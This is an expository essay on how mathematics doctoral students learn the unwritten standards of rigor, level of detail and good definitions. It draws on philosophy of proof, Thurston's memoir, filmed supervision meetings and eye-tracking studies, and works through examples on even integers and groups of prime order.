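# Unwritten standards of proof: how mathematics doctoral students learn them, and which carry over to alignment arguments

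## Formal proofs, ordinary proofs and the difference between them

A mathematical proof is an argument that deduces a statement from others that mathematicians already accept: definitions, earlier theorems and, ultimately, axioms, which nobody proves. Proofs do for mathematics roughly what experiments do for the empirical sciences. Proofs also separate theorems from conjectures. Daily Nous' *Rigor in Math* (2020) quotes an interview in which the philosopher John Burgess described this separation as the point of strict standards. Mathematicians need not ignore a discovery that nobody has proved yet, as long as they label it as a conjecture.

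Published proofs omit most of their logical steps, and there are no written rules for which ones an author may omit. Doctoral students learn this from supervisors, seminars, papers and referees, and they pick up a sense of what makes an argument convincing or a definition good in the same way. How much they have to learn depends on how much published proofs leave out, which is more than most outsiders expect.

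### Two lines against twenty-one

A formal proof is a sequence of formulas in a formal language (one with a fixed alphabet and a fixed grammar), where each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. A machine can check it without any idea of what it is about. An ordinary proof is what mathematicians actually write for one another, in prose and symbols, and it skips a great deal. Here is an ordinary proof that the sum of two even integers is even:

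> Let m and n be even, say m = 2a and n = 2b.
> Then m + n = 2(a + b), so m + n is even.

The formal version below has English words in place of the logical symbols, but otherwise it leaves out nothing.

| Line | Formula | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m is even and n is even | assumption |
| 2 | m is even | from 1 |
| 3 | n is even | from 1 |
| 4 | for all x: x is even if and only if there is a k with x = 2·k | definition |
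| 5 | m is even if and only if there is a k with m = 2·k | 4, with m for x |
| 6 | there is a k with m = 2·k | from 2 and 5 |
| 7 | n is even if and only if there is a k with n = 2·k | 4, with n for x |
| 8 | there is a k with n = 2·k | from 3 and 7 |
| 9 | m = 2·a | 6, with the new name a |
| 10 | n = 2·b | 8, with the new name b |
| 11 | m + n = m + n | law of identity |
| 12 | m + n = 2·a + n | 9 into 11 |
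| 13 | m + n = 2·a + 2·b | 10 into 12 |
| 14 | for all x, y, z: x·(y + z) = x·y + x·z | axiom |
| 15 | 2·(a + b) = 2·a + 2·b | 14, with 2, a, b |
| 16 | m + n = 2·(a + b) | from 13 and 15 |
| 17 | there is a k with m + n = 2·k | from 16 |
| 18 | m + n is even if and only if there is a k with m + n = 2·k | 4, with m + n for x |
| 19 | m + n is even | from 17 and 18 |
| 20 | if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even | closes the assumption in 1 |
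| 21 | line 20 holds for all m and n | from 20 |

Most of the extra lines are bookkeeping, but line 10 prevents an error. Its rule requires a letter not yet in use, and a beginner who writes m = 2a and n = 2a has covered only the case where the two numbers are equal. The two-line version avoids the same error by using different letters, but doesn't explain why they must differ.

The twenty-one-line proof would be even longer if line 14 did not assume the distributive law. Someone starting from the axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive practically all of mathematics, would first have to construct the integers. Burgess and De Toffoli (2022) recall in *What Is Mathematical Rigor?* that Russell and Whitehead needed 379 pages of *Principia Mathematica* to prove formally that 1 + 1 = 2.

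Research papers take bigger shortcuts than a simple arithmetic proof about two numbers. An author may prove one case and remark that the other is similar, write "without loss of generality" and treat a single representative case, or point at a diagram. Each shortcut leaves a gap, a place where the written argument does not show how a step follows from the earlier ones. A gap may be harmless or may hide an error. Burgess and De Toffoli ask how such a text can guarantee that a formal proof exists when the text itself plainly isn't one.

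### The standard view of rigor

Rigor is the quality that a purported proof must have to count as a proof. In a definition quoted in the philosopher Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Burgess says that rigor makes an argument a genuine proof by the standards of present-day journals, and that an argument lacking it is spurious in a way that calls for retraction once somebody notices. This definition identifies the right quality but does not explain what it consists of.

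The usual explanation is that an ordinary proof is rigorous if someone could turn it into a formal one. Hamami calls this the standard view and regards it as almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane wrote in 1986 that a proof in practice is a sketch, with "sufficient detail to make possible a routine translation" into a formal proof. Bourbaki, a group that set out in the 1930s to rebuild mathematics from set theory, had already said much the same, adding that the mathematician judges when the detail suffices by "experience and mathematical flair".

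Mac Lane and Bourbaki both supported the slogan with technical work. Mac Lane's 1934 dissertation described about 20 to 25 kinds of routine step, such as "substitute the definitions", and gave a procedure for expanding each into elementary logic. Bourbaki introduced 63 similar shortcut rules and proved that they were safe.

Hamami develops this into a full account that starts from a student's training. At any moment she has a stock of propositions and a stock of inference rules, which at first are the facts that a first course takes for granted, plus basic logic. Whenever she derives a conclusion from premises, she may add the conclusion to her propositions or turn the derivation into a new rule. Anyone who has worked through the table above has the rule "X is even, Y is even, so X + Y is even" and never needs the twenty-one lines again. Hamami calls the original derivation the rule's certificate.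 When the student later reads a published proof, she breaks its steps into smaller ones until each fits a rule she has. The author may leave this work to her only if the methods for doing it are common knowledge in the field and succeed in a reasonable time.

Translation into a formal proof then runs the training backwards:

1. Fill in the missing steps, so that every inference fits some rule in the trained reader's stock.
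2. Replace each rule by its certificate, and the rules inside the certificates by theirs, until only the beginner's logic and the beginner's axioms remain. This must come to an end, because the training had a beginning.
3. Rewrite the result in the formal language and derive the beginner's axioms from those of set theory.

If mathematicians judge proofs in this way, every proof that they correctly accept has a formal counterpart. Hamami acknowledges that this condition is an empirical claim about what readers do, and that it still needs evidence. The argument also works only if every rule in the expert's stock has a certificate. If a mathematician picked up a pattern of inference by imitation and never derived it, step 2 cannot unpack that rule.

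### What the critics say, and the replies

People who have tried to formalize proofs report that the work is not routine, and the logician John Alan Robinson said that it takes considerable ingenuity. Hamami answers that "routine" here means algorithmic, and that an algorithm can be very laborious. Ashton (2024), in *A Social Epistemological Approach to Mathematical Rigor*, objects that an algorithm operates on a fixed formal language, whereas the starting text is in English. She seems to be right that "algorithmic" is the wrong word, but her objection doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a competent team could always do the conversion somehow. Burgess and De Toffoli think that much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate such stronger and weaker claims.

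Diagrams are a harder case. Geometers and topologists reason with them and count the results as rigorous, though a picture is not a sequence of formulas. The practice has limits on what a reader may infer. In Kenneth Manders's analysis of Euclid, which Ashton cites, a reader may infer from a figure that one region lies inside another, since this survives small distortions of the drawing, but may never infer the exact size of an angle. In 2009 Jeremy Avigad and colleagues in effect answered the difficulty by publishing a formal system that models the proofs of Euclid's *Elements*, including their diagrams. So at least some diagrammatic reasoning can be formalized. Brendan Larvor and De Toffoli object that the formal version is no longer the same proof. Hamami does not think it has to be. He borrows a comparison with compiling a computer program into machine code, where nobody expects the output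 to read like the input. That is a fair answer if the aim is to guarantee correctness, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to understand the theorem.

Then there is history. In a column for mathematicians, CSHPM Notes' *Rigor in Context* (2024), Ashton points out that Euclid seems to give some rigorous proofs long before anyone had defined a formal language. A defender can reply that translatability is a property of the text, which Euclid's proofs could have without his knowing it. For a good deal of later mathematics defenders simply accept the verdict that it was not rigorous. Tatton-Brown (2020), in *Rigour and Proof*, gives the seventeenth-century way of finding the derivative of x². Take a tiny quantity dx, compute ((x + dx)² − x²)/dx = 2x + dx, and drop the dx because it is tiny. If dx is zero, the division is illegitimate; if it is not zero, the answer 2x is only approximate. Jacob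 Bernoulli argued in a similar spirit that

1 = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) − (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …) = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + …

although he knew that the sum in the first bracket is infinite. His conclusion is true. The repair is small: add up only the first n terms on the right, which gives exactly 1 − 1/(n + 1), and let n grow. The repaired argument is rigorous and the original is not, even though both reach the same true result by nearly the same idea.

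Ashton's main objection is that mathematicians are convinced by the steps in front of them, without first persuading themselves that a formal proof could exist. Larvor had made a related point. If an ordinary proof is only evidence that a formal proof exists, it must prove that claim, which is also mathematical, and a regress threatens. Hamami replied to Larvor that readers judge the ordinary proof directly, and that its formalizability follows from their having judged well. This answers both objections, but it means that formalizability no longer explains why anybody believes a proof. *Epistemic Value of Proof* goes further and holds that formalizability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge.

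### Rigor as a trained ability

If readers judge the steps of ordinary proofs directly, we need to know how they learn to judge them well, which Tatton-Brown studies. His students begin with proofs at what he calls the "week 2 level of detail", such as a proof that the square of a non-zero real number is positive, with almost every logical step written out. They write such proofs themselves until they are good at it. Some months later they meet a proof that handles one case and leaves the symmetric case to the reader, and they can now check any step they doubt by proving it in the earlier, explicit style. Proofs continue to leave out more detail through the undergraduate years and graduate textbooks up to research articles. At each stage, students learn which steps are acceptable by using proof skills they already have to check them.

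On this account, a proof is rigorous only if every step beyond the most basic could be proved in appreciably more detail. Seventeenth-century calculus failed this standard because nobody could supply the more detailed proofs. The reader doesn't need to have the detailed proof in mind. For example, it is obvious to anyone who knows some topology that the surface of a cube can be deformed into a sphere without tearing, though writing out the proof could take a while.

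Formalizability is then a by-product, because each level rests on the one below, there are only finitely many levels, and the bottom one is already close to formal. This answers the mathematician Yehuda Rav, who saw no theoretical reason why filling in steps should ever stop. Tatton-Brown gives a crude upper bound for the length of the formal proof of 3.2 million times the original, allowing a factor of 20 at each of five stages. He bases this estimate on his impression of examples, including Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which grew from about 70 pages to 521 in a textbook version for graduate students.

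Hamami holds that the expert has a stock of rules, however large, but Tatton-Brown doubts that any list fixed in advance could suffice, because new proofs keep containing new kinds of inference. Ashton objects that Tatton-Brown's account fits a particular curriculum, and asks about mathematicians who never took a modern analysis course, or who learned analysis from Walter Rudin's terse textbook, which doesn't discuss what a proof is. Tatton-Brown also leaves open exactly how students "adjust their instincts", which is the part one would most like to know. Perhaps no single account is enough. Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, argues that different models capture different functions of rigor, and includes one that treats rigor as an intellectual virtue of the mathematician.

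### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such abilities tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in laboratories. In the early 1970s he followed scientists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, and found that nobody built a working one from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had dealt with people who already had a working laser.

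Collins later distinguished three reasons why knowledge stays tacit. Some knowledge could be written down with enough effort, but the expert keeps it secret, assumes that everybody knows it, or has never noticed relying on it. Some is hard to convey in writing; the equations of balance, for example, are of little help to a cyclist. And some lies in the changing habits of a community, so a newcomer can acquire it only by taking part.

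A tacit standard, as used here, is one that practitioners apply reliably but have not stated as a rule, and may be unable to state. Mathematics probably has both standards that nobody has yet written down and standards that resist being written down. Hamami notes that students usually learn the basic rules of inference by watching a teacher, imitating and submitting exercises for correction. Several textbooks now set out those rules explicitly, so they were of the first kind. How much an audience will accept without explanation looks more like the second kind, a communal habit, since it varies with the field and the decade. A written guide can teach an outsider the whole of a standard only if the sole obstacle is that nobody has written it down.

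Burgess's working formula for rigor contains two such standards. He asks for "enough deductive steps to produce conviction" that a full breakdown into obvious steps is possible in principle, but gives no measure of "enough" or "conviction". He also asks authors to define each new notion clearly in terms of earlier ones, though not in every detail. For example, an author may define a vector space without deciding in what order to list its ingredients. A definition can meet this requirement and still be a poor one. Conviction, level of detail and the quality of definitions are therefore the three standards that doctoral students must learn largely without written rules.

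## How doctoral students pick up the standard

William Thurston, a geometer who later won a Fields Medal, had to learn the standard as a graduate student. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalled that when he arrived at Berkeley, he had trouble imagining how he could prove a new and interesting theorem because he didn't really understand what a proof was. He had presumably written plenty of proofs as an undergraduate. But an exercise gives students a statement that somebody has already proved and a chapter of facts to prove it from, while researchers aren't given a list of facts they may use.

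### Learning what one may quote

He caught on gradually by going to seminars, reading papers and talking to other graduate students. Every field has theorems and techniques that everyone in it accepts and that authors use without proof. Students learn which ones these are by seeing what other papers in the field quote without proof and cite in their bibliographies. They also get some idea of the proofs from other people. They can then quote the same theorems and cite the same works, even if they haven't read all of those works in full. Many accepted facts may have no written source, and nobody minds as long as people in the field are comfortable that the idea works.

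At first Thurston was highly suspicious of this and doubted whether particular ideas were really established. When he asked, people could explain or prove the idea, or refer him to a person or text that would. He also learned that specialists knew some published theorems to be false and some published proofs to be incomplete. A student who relied only on the library could easily have cited them.

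On Hamami's account of rigor, an expert has at some point derived every inference rule she uses and could in principle unpack each one. Thurston's practice complicates this account, because he quoted theorems whose proofs he knew only in outline. The full derivations were spread among other members of the field, and he could get them by asking. Unpacking his proofs would therefore require several people's memories. It would fail at any step that everyone accepts but nobody can prove, and the only way to find such a step is to keep asking for the proof, as a suspicious student does.

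Conversation matters so much because papers convey little of how specialists think. Thurston estimates that one specialist can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in minutes, while presenting it to the same subfield takes an hour-long talk, and the written version is a 15- or 20-page paper that takes hours or days to read. Face to face, people gesture, draw pictures and spend their time on whatever the listener finds hard. When Thurston reads a paper in a field he knows, he looks for the idea between the lines, and often feels he could write out the formal part himself more easily than work out what the authors wrote.

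A newcomer can't read like that, and Thurston admits that his own early papers made things worse. They were about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and they assumed a shared background that was not yet standard in the young field. He thinks many graduate students gave up because the key proofs were too hard to learn. Later, on a different subject, he tried to write down his real thoughts in notes that he mailed to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were inspiring, and that their seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

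Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, count more than 900 citations of Thurston's essay and complain that philosophers and educators often treat it as a disinterested report. Thurston was defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had in effect accused him of claiming theorems for which he had offered only sketches. He answered that other mathematicians had to understand his new ideas before anyone could check the proofs. Hanna and Larvor conclude that his argument strictly applies only to research that runs ahead of the community's ability to assess it. Thurston himself had warned that the pattern varies between fields, and that written documents may count for more in algebra than in geometry.

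This objection applies less to the passage about Berkeley than to the rest of the essay, because the passage describes what he did as a student, long before the quarrel. However, it is still only one man's memory of one department. Hanna and Larvor also warn against the opposite conclusion, that mathematicians share no practice at all, because the documented disagreements come from fairly obscure areas or from the technological frontier.

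Two experiments on inferences from graphs provide better evidence than a memoir that students absorb standards nobody has told them. Suppose a lecturer draws the graph of x − sin x. The function seems to rise everywhere, but a reader can infer this only if the drawing is exact, since a slightly different function that falls in places would look the same. Once the class knows that the function rises everywhere, they can infer from the graph that it crosses the x-axis only once, even if the drawing is inexact. Manders drew the same distinction in writing about Euclid. In 2016 Zhen, Weber and Mejía-Ramos asked mathematics students about inferences like these. The students rejected those that need an exact drawing, and many accepted those that don't. Weber and Mejía-Ramos later put the same questions to professors. Very few accepted an inference that needs an exact drawing, and a little more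 than half accepted the others.

The official rule is that no inference from a picture is rigorous, so the students cannot have learned their distinction from it. Hanna and Larvor infer that they learned it from their professors. That seems likely, although a student could also notice without being taught that hand-drawn curves are imprecise.

### A supervision meeting, move by move

Thurston's account doesn't include a supervisor, but Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2011) describe one in *Does Mathematics Look Certain in the Front, but Fallible in the Back?* For almost a year, the two sociologists attended and filmed a supervisor's weekly meetings with his doctoral students. One student, a first-year working on probability logic, had spent a long time with the supervisor looking for a problem he could manage. They settled on generalizing a theorem the supervisor had already published, about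 a new way to draw inferences from an inconsistent set of statements. (In ordinary logic such a set implies everything, so a new way is needed.) The student therefore had a finished proof of a related result to compare with his own attempt.

The meeting they describe in detail took place a few months into the doctorate, after the student had handed in a sketch of a proof. The supervisor began by telling him that it wasn't detailed enough, and that he doubted whether anybody could prove the result it claimed. The complaint about detail concerns gaps in the text that this reader can't fill, while the doubt concerns the theorem itself, and the supervisor had it before he had found any fault in the argument. A student who hears the two together can learn that how much detail he needs to give depends partly on how surprising his claim is. The supervisor might have accepted an equally detailed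 sketch of a result he expected.

The student replied by explaining the idea more fully at the blackboard, rather than appealing to how sure he felt. For Tatton-Brown, rigor centers on the author's ability to prove a step in more detail when somebody doubts it. Even with the extra detail, the supervisor couldn't see the proof, although he couldn't see an obvious snag either.

Then the supervisor went to the board himself and tried to work through the student's idea, stopping to check that he had it right ("and what you wanna do is …?"). Readers of a published proof do much the same when they rebuild the argument from the text. By watching an expert do this, the student could see which steps the supervisor rebuilt without help and which he had to ask about, and so where the text needed more. A comment in the margin would have given him only the supervisor's verdict.

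The supervisor's questions became more pointed, asking whether something was missing or whether one part of the argument contradicted another. The student gave answers that the supervisor could neither refute nor quite accept, and conceded at one point that "maybe I'm missing out on something". Both took it for granted that unrefuted answers were not enough, because the person who offers a proof has to make it convincing.

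Finally the supervisor explained his doubt. The student was working with a set of n statements, and his argument seemed to give a result that did not depend on n at all. This was much stronger than the supervisor had expected, and he did not believe it. Asking what else the same reasoning would prove can show that an argument is wrong before anyone has found the faulty line. Suppose a student claims to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, but uses no fact about 2 except that it is a whole number. The same argument would show that the square root of 4 is irrational. But the square root of 4 is 2, so the argument must contain an error. Referees are suspicious of overly strong results for the same reason.

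In the example, we know that the stronger claim is false. The supervisor only found his student's claim implausible and couldn't think of a quick counterexample, so the disagreement stayed open. He ended the episode by telling the student, "well I think you should write that one out in detail". He didn't settle the matter by rank or compromise. Writing the argument out would decide it, because the student would either fill the gaps or get stuck. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock did not test what the student learned from the meeting, and he may have drawn other lessons.

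The mathematician Reuben Hersh had compared mathematics to a restaurant, with finished proofs in journals and lectures at the tidy "front", and mathematicians guessing and making mistakes in the messy "back". The recorded meeting looks like the back, because the talk is tentative and fragmentary and neither person is certain. But Greiffenhagen and Sharrock found that the supervisor and the student judged every move by whether they could turn it into a complete and tightly ordered proof. They concluded that informal talk and publication were different stages of the work, with the same standard of proof in both.

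If that is right in general, a doctoral student has only one standard to learn, and can learn it by talking as well as by writing. It is hard to say whether it is, because the supervisor was a logician, and logicians study formal proof. Thurston's geometers, who would accept a fact with no written source, may be less strict in the office. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock say explicitly that they do not mean to describe how mathematicians usually work.

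### What lecturers say while they write

Lecturers present settled theorems with finished proofs, but students can also pick up unwritten standards from what lecturers say along the way. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock also recorded three graduate lecture courses in mathematical logic over several months, and found that the finished proof was only part of what the lecturers presented, because they talked the whole time they were writing. One of them reminded the class of an earlier result and pointed to it on the board. He called a step "a useful trick", which tells students that they can try it on other problems. He warned them that the next line was a funny way of putting things and that they would see why in a minute. Afterwards he told them what the proof amounted to.

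Another lecturer stated a theorem in two parts and remarked that the first part followed from the second, but proved the first part separately because that proof was easier to follow. Students could take from this that the shortest proof is not always the best one to write down. Lecturers also remarked, though rarely, that published papers contain mistakes which even experienced specialists find hard to spot, or that logicians disagree about the correct way to formalize belief. They made these remarks in passing, as if they expected nobody to be shocked.

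Students who watch a proof being written on a blackboard can see the order in which its parts are written, which a finished page hides. Greiffenhagen's *The Materiality of Mathematics* follows a lecturer through an almost forty-minute proof of the completeness theorem for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The theorem states that whenever a conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are true, there is a formal proof of it from the premises. Before most of the students had arrived, the lecturer wrote a three-part lemma at the edge of the right-hand board, from which they could guess that they would need all three parts. He began the proof by writing the opening assumption, then wrote the last line at the bottom of the board and left the space in between to fill in.

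At the board, the students saw that the lecturer had the first and last lines of the proof in place before he started, and then worked to connect them. A beginner reading a printed proof may assume that the author worked forward from the first line to the last. Someone who reads a proof with both ends in mind knows what each step is for, and will notice sooner when a step doesn't help reach the conclusion.

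### How experts and beginners read

People can learn from seminars, meetings and lectures, but watching these events does not show how much anybody learned. There is little direct evidence on doctoral students. Thurston was recalling his own experience, and Greiffenhagen and Sharrock followed one supervisor in one field. Neither account measures a student's judgment at both the start and end of the doctorate. Experiments that compare undergraduates with established mathematicians measure judgment more directly, but they leave out the years in between, so one has to infer what happened during that time.

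Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research-active mathematicians as they judged whether purported proofs were valid. Undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the surface features of the arguments, which suggests that they attended less to the logical structure. Mathematicians were more inclined to look back and forth between consecutive lines, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that they were working harder to infer implicit warrants, the unstated reasons why a line follows from the one before it.

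In the two-line proof about even numbers, for example, a reader who looks back from the second line to the first has to supply the distributive law. Readers of research papers have to fill larger gaps all the time, and getting better at this is very likely a large part of what doctoral students learn. But readers may also look back at a line because they have forgotten it, so eye movements alone don't show that they are making an inference. Inglis and Alcock also found that the experts sometimes appeared to disagree about whether even short arguments were valid.

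Earlier studies listed in *A summary of “Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs”*, a set of reading-group slides, found that novices were often no better than chance at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. Some undergraduates accept a proof of the converse as a proof of the theorem. Given the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, they accept an argument that shows that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too. Some who miss this kind of error later admit that they had not read the theorem before starting on the proof.

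Experts don't always describe their own skill accurately. Many mathematicians report that they skim a proof before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded mathematicians' eye movements as they read entire research papers and individual proofs within them, and found no evidence of skimming. Mathematicians may mean something else by "skim". A student may still learn more from watching a supervisor read, as the logic student did, than from asking how to read.

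In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) again recorded experts and novices, and found negligible differences in how they read when told to judge a proof and when told to understand it. So checking may not be a separate technique added to ordinary reading. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) reported that undergraduates paid better attention to logical relationships, and understood more, after training in self-explanation, which means explaining a text to themselves as they read. At least part of the skill of reading proofs is therefore the kind of tacit knowledge that somebody can put into words and teach.

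### Returning to intuition

The mathematician Terence Tao divides mathematical education into three stages. In the pre-rigorous stage, which generally lasts until the early undergraduate years, students work from examples and loose notions, and mostly compute. They learn calculus through slopes and rates of change. In the rigorous stage, they relearn calculus using the precise definition of a limit, and learn to distrust less precise arguments. In the post-rigorous stage, they return to intuition, which they can now support with rigorous arguments when needed. Ideally, a mathematician reaches this last stage by the end of graduate school, according to *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a commentary on Tao's scheme.

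If so, doctoral students have to unlearn some of what they have just mastered. Tao's *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs* says that the point of rigor is to destroy bad intuition and clarify good intuition, so a student who has become comfortable with rigor should return to her old intuitions and test them. The scheme also explains why readers at earlier stages are baffled by the small local errors in post-rigorous mathematicians' arguments. An experienced reader looks for the idea, as Thurston does, and corrects a wrong sign in passing, but a student who has spent three years learning that every line must be correct stops there and has to learn which errors matter.

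Tao's stages don't explain how students move from one to the next. The LessWrong essay *a tale of two rigours* criticizes universities for teaching post-rigor by pairing students with mentors, such as PhD supervisors, and hoping that something rubs off. It mentions two attempts to do better, Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* and Donald Knuth's *Surreal Numbers*. Knuth wanted his book to teach some of the mental habits that research requires. "Rubs off" is a little unfair to the supervisor in the recorded meeting, who asked specific questions and gave a specific reason for his doubt. But he did not say how much detail would have satisfied him, and he may not have been able to.

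### Rules and the values behind them

Some mathematics educators argue that a student can learn the rules of proof without seeing their purpose, because the rules serve values she doesn't share. They suggest that mathematicians want knowledge that rests on argument alone and holds no matter who is arguing or when, proofs that increase their understanding, and the same standards of reasoning throughout the subject. Each rule of proof writing helps with one of these aims. Mathematicians argue from the stated definition of a concept rather than from a typical example so that the result doesn't depend on anyone's experience. They leave out routine calculations so that the reader can follow the main idea.

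A student who doesn't have these aims sees a set of arbitrary demands. She may obey them, but she will apply them in the wrong places, and she won't understand why an experienced author breaks one. Suppose she has to prove a trigonometric identity. She writes the identity down, simplifies both sides, and arrives at something obviously true. Her teacher objects that this method could prove anything, since squaring both sides of −2 = 2 gives the true statement 4 = 4. She answers that the example doesn't apply to her proof, because all of her steps can be reversed and squaring can't.

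She is right about her own proof. The teacher wants forms of argument that readers can trust without checking each time whether the steps are reversible. A student who has never wanted that will not be persuaded by a bad argument about a different statement. Teachers have the same trouble when they warn against generalizing from examples. They often cite the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a perfect square, which holds for more than the first 10²⁵ natural numbers and then fails. Some students remain unimpressed, and they have a point outside mathematics, where a commuter whose train has been late three days in a row can reasonably expect a delay today.

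The educators offer this as a conjecture, mainly about students well below doctoral level. People who choose to do a mathematics doctorate presumably share most of the values already. The idea still helps explain the doctoral years, because the values can conflict. A proof that includes every step leaves less room for hidden errors but is harder to understand. No rule can set the right amount of detail for all readers, so an author has to balance these two aims for a particular audience. When a supervisor says a sketch needs more detail, they are correcting how the student balanced them.

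### Learning from marks

Students get marked proofs back long before a supervisor reads their sketches. How much they can learn from a mark depends on whether professors agree about it. In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs*, Moore (2016) asked four professors to score six undergraduates' proofs of elementary theorems out of 10 points. In a second interview, the professors read one another's marks and comments, scored three of the proofs again, and then scored a seventh. On five of the seven proofs, the scores differed by at least 3 points.

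The four professors agreed that logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding matter most in a well-written proof, and that notation, layout and grammar should count for little in the score. These criteria were difficult to apply. Moore found that the professors had to judge both how serious an error was and what thinking had led the student to make it. One professor can take a missing step for a slip while another takes the same step for a misunderstanding.

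A bare score can't teach a student much under these conditions. If she gets 6 out of 10, she doesn't know whether her proof has a serious gap, whether the professor suspects she didn't understand it, or whether another professor would have given her a 9. Four professors are too few to show how common such differences are, and Moore studied the professors, not whether students' later proofs improved. Comments can convey more than scores, especially if the student has to act on them. Pinto and Cooper describe a lecturer who let students revise and resubmit their proofs several times. This let him comment on the overall argument first and leave local errors for a later round, much as a supervisor does at a blackboard, but more slowly.

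A researcher analyzed the comments a topologist wrote on homework in her small graduate course. Most of her six students were starting postgraduate degrees, and she saw the assignments as practice for publishing. She thought a proof needs an idea that makes it work, and then a write-up that convinces editors and reviewers. When marking, she gave the idea more weight. One student misread the definition of a space in the problem, so he was proving the wrong thing, but he lost only one point out of six because the plan of his proof was sound. She corrected many writing faults in the margin but did not mention them in her overall comment.

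The researcher also noticed that the grader's overall comments were usually about the proof when a solution earned full marks, but tended to be about the student when it did not. The grader told the researcher that she hadn't thought about this at all.

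## How much detail a proof needs

A proof with every step written out is harder to follow, because the reader has to find the few steps essential to the argument among dozens that anyone in the field could have supplied. A student whose supervisor keeps asking for more detail could easily miss this and conclude that the longest proof is the safest. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein and Ashton, 2023) quotes Henri Poincaré, who compared a reader who follows only the logic to someone watching chess who knows only how the pieces move. Such a spectator can confirm that each move is legal but doesn't know why the player chose it.

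Too much detail can also mean that the author had the wrong reader in mind. *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016) complains of authors who seem to write mainly to convince themselves that their theorem is correct. Such an author is embarrassed to explain anything and "hides behind the details". The book also complains of authors who write as if all their readers were Poincaré. The philosopher Paul Grice thought the proper degree of explicitness lies somewhere between two extremes, and that it would be good to find out what determines where.

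### One theorem for three readers

Authors give very different amounts of space to the theorem that every group of prime order is cyclic. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to get an element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The hours on a clock form a group under addition if we write 0 for 12. In this group, 9 + 5 = 2, the identity is 0, and the inverse of 5 is 7. The order of a group is the number of its elements, so this one has order 12.

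A finite group is cyclic if some single element produces all the others when combined with itself repeatedly. The clock is cyclic, because adding 1 repeatedly reaches every hour. (Adding 3 repeatedly reaches only 3, 6, 9 and 0.) A pair of light switches gives a group that is not cyclic. Its elements are the four things one can do with the switches: flip the left one, flip the right one, flip both, or leave them alone. Doing any of these twice puts the switches back as they were, so none of them produces all four. By the theorem, every group whose order is a prime number is cyclic.

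In a research paper, the theorem might take up half a sentence:

> Since G has order p, it is cyclic, and so …

The reader supplies everything else from memory, including that p is prime, as it usually is in algebra. If the author stopped to prove the theorem, an algebraist would probably wonder what was unusual about this group.

The author of an undergraduate textbook has to prove it:

> Let G be a group of prime order p, and let g be an element of G other than the identity. The powers of g form a subgroup of G. By Lagrange's theorem, the order of this subgroup divides p, so it is 1 or p. It is not 1, since the subgroup contains both g and the identity. So it is p, the subgroup is all of G, and G is cyclic.

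The powers of g are the elements obtained by combining g, or its inverse, with itself any number of times. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the clock. Lagrange's theorem states that the order of a subgroup of a finite group divides the order of the group, as 4 divides 12. The student has to remember this theorem from an earlier chapter. She also has to see for herself why G has an element other than the identity, why the powers of g form a subgroup, and why a subgroup with p elements is all of G.

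A version close to a formal proof spares her most of that work. Here e stands for the identity.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G is a group of order p, and p is prime | assumption |
| 2 | p > 1 | from 1, definition of a prime |
| 3 | there is an x in G with x ≠ e | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | g is in G and g ≠ e | 3, with the new name g |
| 5 | H is the set of all x in G with x = gⁿ for some integer n | definition of H |
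| 6 | e is in H | 5, since e = g⁰ |
| 7 | g is in H | 5, since g = g¹ |
| 8 | if x and y are in H, so is xy | 5, since gᵐgⁿ = gᵐ⁺ⁿ |
| 9 | if x is in H, so is its inverse | 5, since g⁻ⁿ is the inverse of gⁿ |
| 10 | H is a subgroup of G | from 6, 8 and 9 |
| 11 | the order of H divides the order of G | 10, by Lagrange's theorem |
| 12 | the order of H divides p | from 1 and 11 |
| 13 | the order of H is 1 or p | from 1 and 12 |
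| 14 | the order of H is more than 1 | from 4, 6 and 7 |
| 15 | the order of H is p | from 13 and 14 |
| 16 | H = G | from 1, 5 and 15 |
| 17 | every element of G is gⁿ for some integer n | from 5 and 16 |
| 18 | G is cyclic | from 17 |
| 19 | every group of prime order is cyclic | closes the assumption in 1 |

A computer checking the proof would need still more detail. Somebody would have to prove the rules for exponents in lines 8 and 9 by induction, and line 11 uses Lagrange's theorem, whose proof splits G into non-overlapping blocks the size of H.

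The idea of the proof is that a prime has no divisors between 1 and itself, so no subgroup can have an intermediate size. This idea appears in the third sentence of the textbook proof. In the table it appears in lines 11 to 13, which look no different from lines 6 to 10, though those would be the same for any element of any group. The table is still useful to a beginner who doubts that the powers of g form a subgroup, because she can look up the line where her doubt arises.

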